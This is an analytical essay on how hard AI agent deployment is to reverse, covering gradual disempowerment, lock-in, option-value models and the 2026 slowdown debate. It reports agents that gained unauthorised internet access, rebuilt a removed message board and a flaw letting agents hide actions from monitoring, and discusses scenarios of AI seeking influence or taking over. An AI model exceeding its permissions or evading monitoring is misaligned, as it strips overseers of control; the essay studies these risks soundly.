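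How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. The estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap shrank by nine months. Test scores can also make a model look closer to the leaders than it is in everyday work.

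OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the July incident. If open-source models lag by three months to a year, people could download one with these abilities between October 2026 and July 2027. The lag may be longer, because Epoch AI compared publicly available models, whereas the main model in the incident was for internal use only. Either way, developers and governments can count on only months to prepare for agents that nobody can recall.

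People can reduce the dangers of an old model even if copies of it last forever. Defenders can use newer models to find the flaws that the old one can exploit, and software companies can fix them. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so many people who build agents on them rent computers from hosting companies. A government could order those companies to stop running a particular model, which would leave only the users with enough hardware of their own. This partial recall is impractical for a smaller model that runs on a laptop.

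### Replies and the problem of late discovery

An optimist can answer that people found and contained the incidents, that developers paused work and made repairs, and that most agents have narrow permissions.

The first reply is true of the incidents we know about, but it would be true of them no matter how many others remained hidden, because an incident enters the record only when someone finds it. More than 100 organisations received notices after OpenAI began searching its old records, which suggests that many cases had gone unrecognised at first.

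Late discovery also reduces the value of a quick shutdown. If an agent does harm at a constant rate *r*, the total harm is

*r* × (time to discovery + time to stop).

If harm takes 68 days to discover and one day to stop, it lasts 69 days. Cutting the time to stop it from a day to an hour would reduce the total by about 1.4%, while cutting the time to discovery to a week would reduce it by 88%. A better off switch is therefore of little use until someone knows to use it. For some harm, even a week is too long. A hospital can't take back a drug that a patient has received, for example, though it can cancel an order before the supplier sends it.

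The second reply has the same weakness, since people can repair only problems they understand. OpenAI's repair in early July removed the message board but did not prevent agents from building another one that day. More recent repairs may be better, but outsiders have not confirmed this. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

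There is also some evidence that detection is getting faster. Agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the decisive alert, whereas OpenAI apparently halted work within about a day of the similar incident in September. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, particularly since everyone at the company was watching for such incidents by September. If developers regularly published the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and its discovery, outsiders could see whether monitoring was keeping up with the agents' abilities. A sustained fall in that time would be strong evidence against the third step.

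Narrow permissions are the best protection for agents in ordinary use, because they limit the harm even when nobody is watching. Anthropic's data suggest that most agents already have some such safeguard. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and point out that this helps whether a failure comes from a simple fault or from a conflict between the agent's goals and people's intentions. For example, if the hospital's supplier refuses any order above €2,000 unless a buyer calls to confirm it, the limit holds even when the agent ignores its instructions.

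Permissions are harder to define for more capable agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that choose among functions people have written from agents that write and run new code. People can list everything the first kind can do, but for the second kind, one permission to run code can cover actions that nobody thought of. For this reason, the paper argues against giving agents complete freedom to write and run code. Companies may still choose the second kind because it can do more, and Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to widen permissions over time.

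An agent can make mistakes even within strict limits. One that is allowed to order only approved drugs from approved suppliers for less than €2,000 can still order the wrong strength of insulin. The hospital can cancel the delivery if someone reads the order soon enough, but otherwise a patient could be injured.

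## Gradual loss of human influence

Suppose the hospital's agent never orders the wrong insulin. It obeys every instruction, costs less than the buyers it replaced and makes fewer mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their society even if every AI system worked this well. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in all three. The paper's claim is the most ambitious version of step 4, the claim that the changes will be large and lasting.

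### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people fairly well, and asks why. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Their argument has six premises:

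1. The economy, culture and the state mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so because people steer them and because they need human labour, consent and participation.
3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their power to steer.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
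5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

In the American economy, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Firms pay workers because they need them, and they make what workers want because workers have money to spend. If AI did the work, the money now paid to workers would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make things for everyone else. A few years of rising wages would not rule this out, because wages might rise at first, as the remaining human tasks became more valuable, and then collapse as AI took over the last of them.

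A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, including €60 billion from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops all wages for a month costs the government €5 billion in revenue. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only €12 billion a year, the same strike costs €1 billion. The strike also stops less of the country's production, so the government has less reason to negotiate.

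In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Kulveit compares such a government to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. The comparison is reasonable, but political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to authoritarianism. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people built while the state relied on them may survive after it stops relying on them. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

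The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined a community tended to die out with it. AI systems could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for other models, and a few lines of text could later produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. But the episode did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

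A healthy institution could correct a failing one, but each such remedy relies more on an institution that AI may also be weakening. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI's owners and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would limit the government, but it would also increase the damage that manipulated opinion could do.

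### Harm without a faulty agent

If the hospital, the travel company and most other employers in a town replaced their staff with agents, residents would lose their wages and their ability to strike. If the town council also used agents to draft its rules and answer residents' letters, they would lose the officials they used to argue with. All the agents would be doing what their owners asked, and inspecting any one of them would reveal nothing wrong. Nobody would have planned this, since each employer would only have been keeping up with its competitors.

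Paul Christiano described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, but what they actually want is often harder to measure. A police force, for example, could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. If every institution did this, its figures would improve while people slowly lost their ability to correct its course. Another part of his scenario does require faulty AI, in which systems learn to seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

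Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) imagines companies automating their management. In the main story, they increasingly trade with other automated companies, which respond faster, and together they form a "production web" that can keep growing without human workers or customers. These companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and people can't agree on when to stop them. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. This is his personal judgement, and no data on existing automated companies support a figure that precise.

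### A model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, tried to make this loss of influence measurable. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Its central idea is the decisive coalition. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) gives the standard definition, under which a coalition is decisive if the whole group's decision follows its members' preference whenever they all prefer one option to another. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

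Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions (groups that can settle a decision) are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems. They identify three ways people can lose influence. Organisations can automate people out of a decision, give AI systems a say in it, or let AI systems choose which options people see.

Suppose the hospital has a five-member committee that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if the hospital abolishes two seats or gives some seats to copies of the same AI model, which always vote alike.

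| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 1 | 3 | 0 |

With two AI systems on the committee, the three people can still win if they all agree, but the AI systems need the support of only one person. When the hospital replaces just one more person with AI, the AI systems win every vote and the two remaining people have no power. Moon and Boudreaux call this the end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

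Identifying this state requires knowing who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all its members, but the jurors have lost no influence.

AI can also control the outcome without having a vote. For example, if a doctor, a nurse and an accountant must choose between a scanner, more staff and a new roof, an agent could control the outcome by narrowing the choice to two options.

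| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Scanner | Staff | Roof |
| Nurse | Staff | Roof | Scanner |
| Accountant | Roof | Scanner | Staff |

If the agent shortlists the scanner and staff, the scanner wins two votes to one. Between staff and the roof, staff wins, and between the roof and the scanner, the roof wins. Whoever picks the shortlist therefore picks the winner, even though all three people vote freely and any two can outvote the third. An agent that left out an option because of a badly chosen cost limit would have the same effect as one that left it out to manipulate the voters.

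A different voting rule doesn't easily solve this problem. A rule that fully prevents such manipulation must either make one member a dictator or risk overriding a preference that everyone shares. The committee can better protect itself by asking for the full list.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system may make. He stresses the trend in these measures, because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much these systems spend without supervision, the share of popular content that people create, and how complex laws have become.

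Some of these signs are ambiguous. A fall in overrides or a high approval rate may mean that people are careless or that the agent is better. Planting errors and checking whether people catch them could show which. Rising complexity may also have causes other than agents, because laws were growing longer before language models existed.

### Why such a state might last

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain their influence. They may have lost the skills they need, removing AI from many institutions would be expensive, and AI systems in control might not give power back. The first two already make agents hard to give up. The third applies only if AI systems hold enough power to refuse.

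None of this shows that the change would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it, and that each claim needs its own evidence. People who had not regained their influence by a particular date might still regain it later.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known case that AI could make an institution's goals permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, and correct any copying errors. It could also consult a preserved copy of an earlier system about how to interpret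 those goals. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

Their argument applies whether or not the goals are good. A dictator could preserve a tyranny this way, and a federation of democracies could preserve its constitution. Lock-in could therefore happen without people losing influence to AI, if a small group of people kept control and excluded everyone else.

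The philosopher William MacAskill considers a wider range of possibilities in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely good and bad outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would then fall by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. He attributes most of the reduction in variance to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who don't age. MacAskill says he isn't confident that these things will happen.

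A government could secure its power permanently in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a short period of secure power can lead to a longer one, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, leaders whose power was secure for ten years could use that time to develop surveillance that kept it secure for thirty. A rebellion or a rival state could still end this process at any stage.

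These arguments depend on conditions that today's agents don't meet.

| Condition | Who relies on it | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in almost every role | Kulveit and colleagues | Agents are routine in software but not in most other work |
| States can manage without human taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Kulveit and colleagues | States still need all three |
| AI systems keep the same goals for generations | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Developers often replace models within months |
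| No rival can overthrow the institution | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Many states and companies compete |

Better models could change the first two conditions gradually. Changing the other two would require someone to build an institution unlike any that exists and to persuade or defeat everyone who opposed it. The wide use of current agents could make that easier, but wouldn't bring it about.

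### Would people let it happen?

In an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička argues that they leave out too much of how societies behave, including strikes, protests and the way people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, widespread fear of losing control to AI could lead people to restrict it before they lose control, making the prediction false. Jedlička calls such a change of course a "social singularity".

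He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Some people would depend on AI companies for their income while others lost their jobs to AI, and the two groups might fight over the future of AI. Many of those who lost their jobs would be skilled professionals, who may organise better than workers displaced in the past.

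Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance. They expect states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Whether that works depends on how loyal and capable future security systems are. They also warn that if cautious countries fall behind economically, the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least influence. This second possibility is more worrying because the differences between countries, which Jedlička finds reassuring, would then put pressure on those that hold back.

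The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, one of Jedlička's examples, supports both sides. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI, which shows that people can change the terms on which it spreads. But they won because the studios still needed them. A strike by people whom AI could fully replace would have much less force, as premise 3 implies. People may therefore have a better chance of resisting successfully before AI can do their jobs than afterwards.

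Jedlička concedes that crushing a revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His critique therefore gives good reason to expect a less smooth path, but it doesn't show that people would end up with their influence intact.

### Voters, courts and owners

People have sources of power that don't depend on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these societies still need most other people's work, and that human officials count pensioners' votes and human judges protect their rights. Even so, pensioners show that a group can keep its influence without being economically useful, at least while elections and courts last.

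Courts can annul an agent's decision, and legislatures can require a person to make such decisions instead. Shareholders can dismiss a board that has delegated too much to agents. The argument assumes that agents follow instructions. If they do, voters and owners could also use them to find out where they are losing influence and how to regain it. Owners who see the danger would still need to cooperate, because one who acts alone may lose money.

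Owners' control would protect owners, but most people own few shares. A country could therefore remain under human control while most of its people lost the bargaining power their work gave them. Whether this counts as a loss of human influence depends on whose influence matters. Writers who worry about humanity as a whole can overlook this outcome, but for the people affected it might be little better than rule by machines.

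Democracy can also weaken without agents. Lazar and Cuéllar cite figures showing that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion (52% of the world's population) in 2016 to 2.3 billion (28%) in 2024. Much of the fall probably reflects the reclassification of one very large country, India. In 2024, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. These figures show that political influence can be lost and regained, and that researchers shouldn't assume agents caused any future decline.

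### What researchers have measured so far

Nobody has yet documented a country, or even an industry, where agents caused the lasting loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The nearest evidence concerns individuals. IXO's *Who’s in Charge?*, a post on a technology company's website, describes an Anthropic study that searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which users let the model shape their beliefs, values or actions. *I started with a workplace question* suggests that people who hand their judgement to AI like this may become less able to challenge it, and that many such cases could together cause society to lose influence.

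It is plausible but unproven that relying on AI for personal decisions leads people to lose influence over society. A man who lets a chatbot write a message to his sister gives up a decision but keeps his vote and his job. An institution can also deprive people of influence even if none of them uses AI personally, for example when a council gives residents' complaints to an agent.

The lack of cases is weak evidence against the argument, because the argument's main conditions haven't been met. If agents do little of a country's work, we should expect its government to need people about as much as before. The lack of cases does count against the claim that the process is already far advanced.

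### Cheap agents and ordinary people

Agents could also spread influence more widely. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he once thought were beyond him. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an agent read her lease, find the relevant law and draft a complaint.

An agent may help a tenant write a much stronger letter to her landlord, but she may still lose more often if he owns 2,000 flats and uses better agents to answer every complaint at once. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people become richer and more capable while their share of power shrinks. Because agents can improve people's lives while reducing their influence, users' satisfaction doesn't show whether they have lost influence.

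Cheap agents will probably help the weaker side in disputes where it lacked only information or time, since the stronger side already had lawyers. But they will probably help the richer side when the result depends on how much computing power each side can buy.

### Evidence that would favour each side

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that come to rely less on taxes from wages should become less responsive to ordinary citizens than similar governments that don't. This should show in their policies, such as cuts to public services that most voters want to keep, even where elections continue as before. Attempts to return decisions from AI to people should also fail more often, or cost more, in the institutions that have delegated the most.

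Their critics should expect voters, courts and unions to keep succeeding in such attempts after AI has taken over much of the work. If wages in a country fell to a small share of national income, but its citizens could still raise taxes on AI companies and remove agents from public offices, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. Repeated cases of tenants, patients or small firms using agents to win disputes that they used to lose would also be strong evidence against it.

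Researchers can't use today's figures to decide between the two, because human labour is still essential almost everywhere. They might get earlier evidence by comparing towns where one large employer replaces most of its staff with agents and similar towns where the employer keeps its staff, and recording how often the council changes its plans after residents object. If councils changed their plans less often in the towns that lost jobs, that would support the claim that people lose influence when others no longer need their work. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against the claim, because the residents would still vote in a country that needed most of its workers.

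## Adapting, steering or holding back

People who expect the use of agents to be hard to reverse may still give opposite advice. One may conclude that society should prepare for agents because they are coming whatever anyone does, while another may conclude that society should hold them back because any mistake will last.

They disagree about whether society can still prevent or slow the use of agents, which is a separate question from whether the effects can be undone. Graffiti, for example, can be hard to prevent but easy to paint over, while the publication of a secret can be easy to prevent but impossible to undo.

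| | Easy to undo later | Hard to undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Society can still slow it | Try it and see | Hold back until more is known |
| It will happen anyway | Fix problems as they appear | Prepare before it arrives |

The first four steps of the argument can only show that the right-hand column applies. Anyone who concludes that society must simply adapt also has to show that it can't hold back, or that holding back would do too much harm. Gwern's point about competition partly supports this, but competitive pressure depends on the law. For example, both travel companies would have kept their staff if a court had made them refund most of what their agents' mistakes cost.

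The right advice also depends on who receives it. A booking clerk can't stop her industry from adopting agents, so she would be wise to learn another skill. Her country's parliament, however, can decide whether to restrict their use.

In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a chapter of expert essays, Day, Jackson and Cascio warn that people may adapt to AI without deciding to. Day expects most people to accept it as passively as they accepted mobile phones. Jackson replies that no technological outcome is inevitable and points to universities that have gone back to oral or handwritten exams. Those universities accept that their students have AI but keep it out of the exam room. This is an example of steering, a third option in which people let a technology spread but choose where, how fast and on what terms.

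### Collingridge's dilemma

Steering is difficult because people tend to learn a technology's effects late. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In its first year with agents, the travel company could have gone back to its clerks within weeks, but it had no record of the agents' mistakes. Ten years later it has that record, but too few trained clerks to go back quickly.

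The dilemma is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. Doctors warned about leaded petrol when it was new, but governments did nothing for decades, so early knowledge isn't always enough. Chemists discovered the danger of CFCs after more than 40 years of use, but countries still gave them up.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that are easy to correct, so that being wrong matters less. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem.

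Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but couldn't say what form they would take. It therefore supported measures that "preserve optionality", such as laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for compulsory testing. Waiting for clearer evidence avoids badly aimed rules, but it has the drawback that Collingridge described, because customers kept building on the models while governments waited.

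Agents are spreading unevenly, which gives late adopters some chance to learn from early ones. Software companies have already reorganised around agents but most hospitals haven't, so a hospital can find out what happened to programmers' skills before its own staff lose any of theirs. The lesson won't transfer perfectly, since mistakes in code are usually easier to undo than mistakes in treatment.

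### The value of waiting

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which they call option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that people facing an irreversible decision should demand more than a positive expected return if they can learn something by waiting. Arrow and Fisher had in mind decisions such as whether to develop a natural area.

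Suppose a health service is deciding whether to let agents manage prescriptions. If it deploys them now, it gains 10 in the first period, and in the second it either gains another 10, with probability 0.7, or loses 40, with probability 0.3. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period but finds out which of the two will happen.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
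| Wait, then deploy only if the news is good | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Deploy now, and undo it at a cost of 5 if the news is bad | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 15.5 |

A manager who ignored the chance to learn more before deciding would deploy at once, because an expected gain of 5 is better than nothing. Waiting is better still, because it avoids the loss of 40. But if the service can reverse the deployment cheaply, deploying now is by far the best choice.

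If undoing the deployment costs *c*, deploying now is worth 17 − 0.3*c*, which is more than 7 as long as *c* is below about 33. The service would therefore be right to deploy now even if going back cost three times its first-period gain.

The case for waiting is more fragile. If the first period's gain were above 12, the service should deploy even with no way back. The service must also learn something by waiting. If nobody can discover the agents' faults without using them, the service will know no more next period than it does now. It would then expect to lose 5 by deploying, so it would never deploy, and waiting would be worth nothing. Waiting is better than deploying with no way back only if the service has at least a 71% chance of learning the answer while it waits.

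A small trial can solve this problem. Suppose the service deploys agents in a tenth of its hospitals, can't remove them from those hospitals, and learns as much as it would from using them everywhere. It earns 1 now. If the news is good, it expands and earns 10. If the news is bad, it loses 4. The trial is worth 1 + 7 − 1.2 = 6.8, almost as much as waiting for free information and more than deploying everywhere at once.

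### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy over many years. They give language models in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be impossible to roll back, even if it turns out that students learn less. Their main assumptions are these:

- Every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one, and the new one improves faster.
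- The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks, which harms each sector that uses it. The harm grows with the technology's abilities.
- When a disaster happens, some sectors that use the technology can't switch back.
- Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely, and people learn this however many sectors use the technology.

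In the simplest case, a sector should adopt the new technology once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *G*)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, where *N* is its output under the new technology and *O* is its output under the old. The right side is the expected loss, where *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is the old technology's future output plus the harm in excess of the new technology's output. The harm is *δ* times the new technology's output, *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and *r* is the rate at which people discount the future.

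Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the harm would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies their rule to these numbers for as long as no disaster occurs.

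| Years | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted if the new technology grows at 2.6% | Sectors that should have adopted if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as the danger of a disaster recedes. A better technology should take longer to spread, about 59 years instead of 43, partly because a more capable technology would do more harm in a disaster. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. This result depends on the assumption that a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. In sectors where the harm would be small, faster growth should speed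 adoption up.

Firms left to themselves would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the harm. For example, if the health service's supplier had to pay for only a quarter of the loss of 40, deploying now would be worth 10 + 7 − 3 = 14 to it, twice as much as waiting. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears only the square root of the harm, so it counts a harm of four times output as only twice output. The technology that grows at 2.6% then spreads to every sector after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and adopt it early, even though the harm to democracy would be severe.

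A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected harm that each firm ignores. With the same numbers, the tax on the most dangerous sector would start at about 99% of its output, which amounts to a ban, and fall to about 16% after 40 years. A single tax rate for every sector could delay adoption but couldn't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Where governments can't set separate rates, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the other sectors choose whether to use it.

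This does not show that agents should take 40 years to spread. The inputs are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain they are. Two of their assumptions also fit agents badly. People find many of an agent's faults only by using it, which favours early trials over simply waiting. A year without bad news is reassuring only if people would notice a disaster, but OpenAI took 68 days to recognise what its own agents were doing, and a profession could lose its skills for years before anyone measured the loss.

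The value of being able to reverse adoption depends less on the exact numbers. If the chance of being stuck with the technology that grows at 2.6% fell from 50% to 10%, it should reach every sector after about 22 years instead of 43. People who want agents to spread quickly therefore have their own reason to fund ways to reverse adoption.

### Limits on autonomy

Some proposals would restrict what agents may do. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much control people give them. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between two paths; at the third, it decides how to use a tool; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the highest level, writes and runs its own code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building such agents because they see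 many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their posts before people compared warning systems and found the mistake. The case shows the value of human checks, but the people checking had a second source of information. A buyer who sees only the agent's summary of an order has nothing to compare it with.

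Supporters of full autonomy answer that the most capable AI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and would bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people could build such systems and still keep some control over them.

A ban on full autonomy would reduce the danger of losing control, but would do little about dependence. The agents that replaced the travel company's clerks look up and pay for flights with tools that people wrote, so they aren't fully autonomous and would remain legal. The company would still depend on them because it would have no clerks to do the work.

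### Resilience and stronger institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would be hard to enforce and would make everyone rely on a few companies. They would rather strengthen defenses where harm would occur, for example by repairing software flaws faster and collecting better reports of incidents. Such measures are useful even if AI proves less dangerous than people fear.

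Their case is strongest for harms that people can see and survive, and weaker for strictly irreversible harms and for a loss of skill so gradual that nobody knows when to start recovering. It also assumes that adoption will be slow enough to leave time for defences, which is a safer assumption for hospitals than for software companies.

Lazar and Cuéllar focus more on politics. They argue that democracies were weak before agents arrived, partly because of inequality and the power of large companies. They want people to urgently rebuild the institutions that let citizens govern themselves, and developers to design agents that support democracy. Stronger courts and parliaments would make every later choice easier, including giving agents up. But countries usually need years or decades to rebuild institutions, while firms can replace a department with agents in months.

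### The dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers were improving AI too fast to do it safely. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that his reasons were early signs that AI was helping to improve itself and the break-in at Hugging Face. He called for slower progress, not a halt, so that work on safety and monitoring could catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists the three stages of his plan. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China.

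Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too, but added that a handful of companies shouldn't control the process. Others objected for different reasons.

| Who | Objection |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | The country that wins the AI race wins overall |
| David Sacks, an investor | A company that wants to slow down can do so by itself |
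| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Companies already have good reasons to make AI safe |
| Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company | Large companies would set rules for their competitors, like a cartel |
| *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper | The plan would hold China back and protect American dominance |
| David Krueger, an AI researcher | Slowing down isn't enough, and governments should stop the development of more powerful AI indefinitely |

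Sacks's objection overlooks competition, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Zuckerberg can point to a counterexample, since The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Meta delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. That shows a company can delay one product alone, which is much less damaging to it than staying behind for years.

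Gomez's worry is more serious, because Amodei did ask for exemptions from competition law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, partly shares it. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and thinks regulation can change how a technology develops. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A commercial interest like this is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

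The dispute is about how fast developers build better models, which is separate from how fast other people come to depend on existing ones. If every developer stopped tomorrow, the travel company could still let its last five clerks go, because its current agents already make the bookings. A slowdown would give monitoring time to catch up and would delay when agents could take over harder jobs. Slowing dependence itself would take measures aimed at users, such as Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes and temporary bans.

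### Measures that keep reversal possible

Several measures could help whether or not development slows. They protect different levels of reversal.

| Measure | Reversal it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallbacks | Giving up agents for a task | Staff, stock and practice that seem wasteful in good years |
| Portable data and interfaces | Leaving one supplier | Converting records and testing the new system |
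| Agent identification and logs | Undoing the effects of past use | Storage, staff to read the logs, loss of privacy |
| Limited permissions | Undoing effects, by preventing those that would be permanent | Slower work and more human decisions |
| Staged release | All four levels, while few people use the system | Later benefits |

A fallback has to be tested because a plan on paper can be wrong. The hospital could switch its ordering agent off for one day every three months. The first test would show, while the shelves were still full, that its two buyers can't place all the essential orders. Later tests would keep the buyers in practice. Cascio counts such backup capacity among the basic conditions of resilience, and Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out. This measure is the only one of the five that preserves an established alternative to agents, but a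 manager cutting costs would probably drop it first.

Portable data lets a company take its records, instructions and the agent's stored memories to another supplier. Nadella wants every firm to be able to do this, so that none depends on a single supplier. Portable data won't help a firm that wants to stop using agents.

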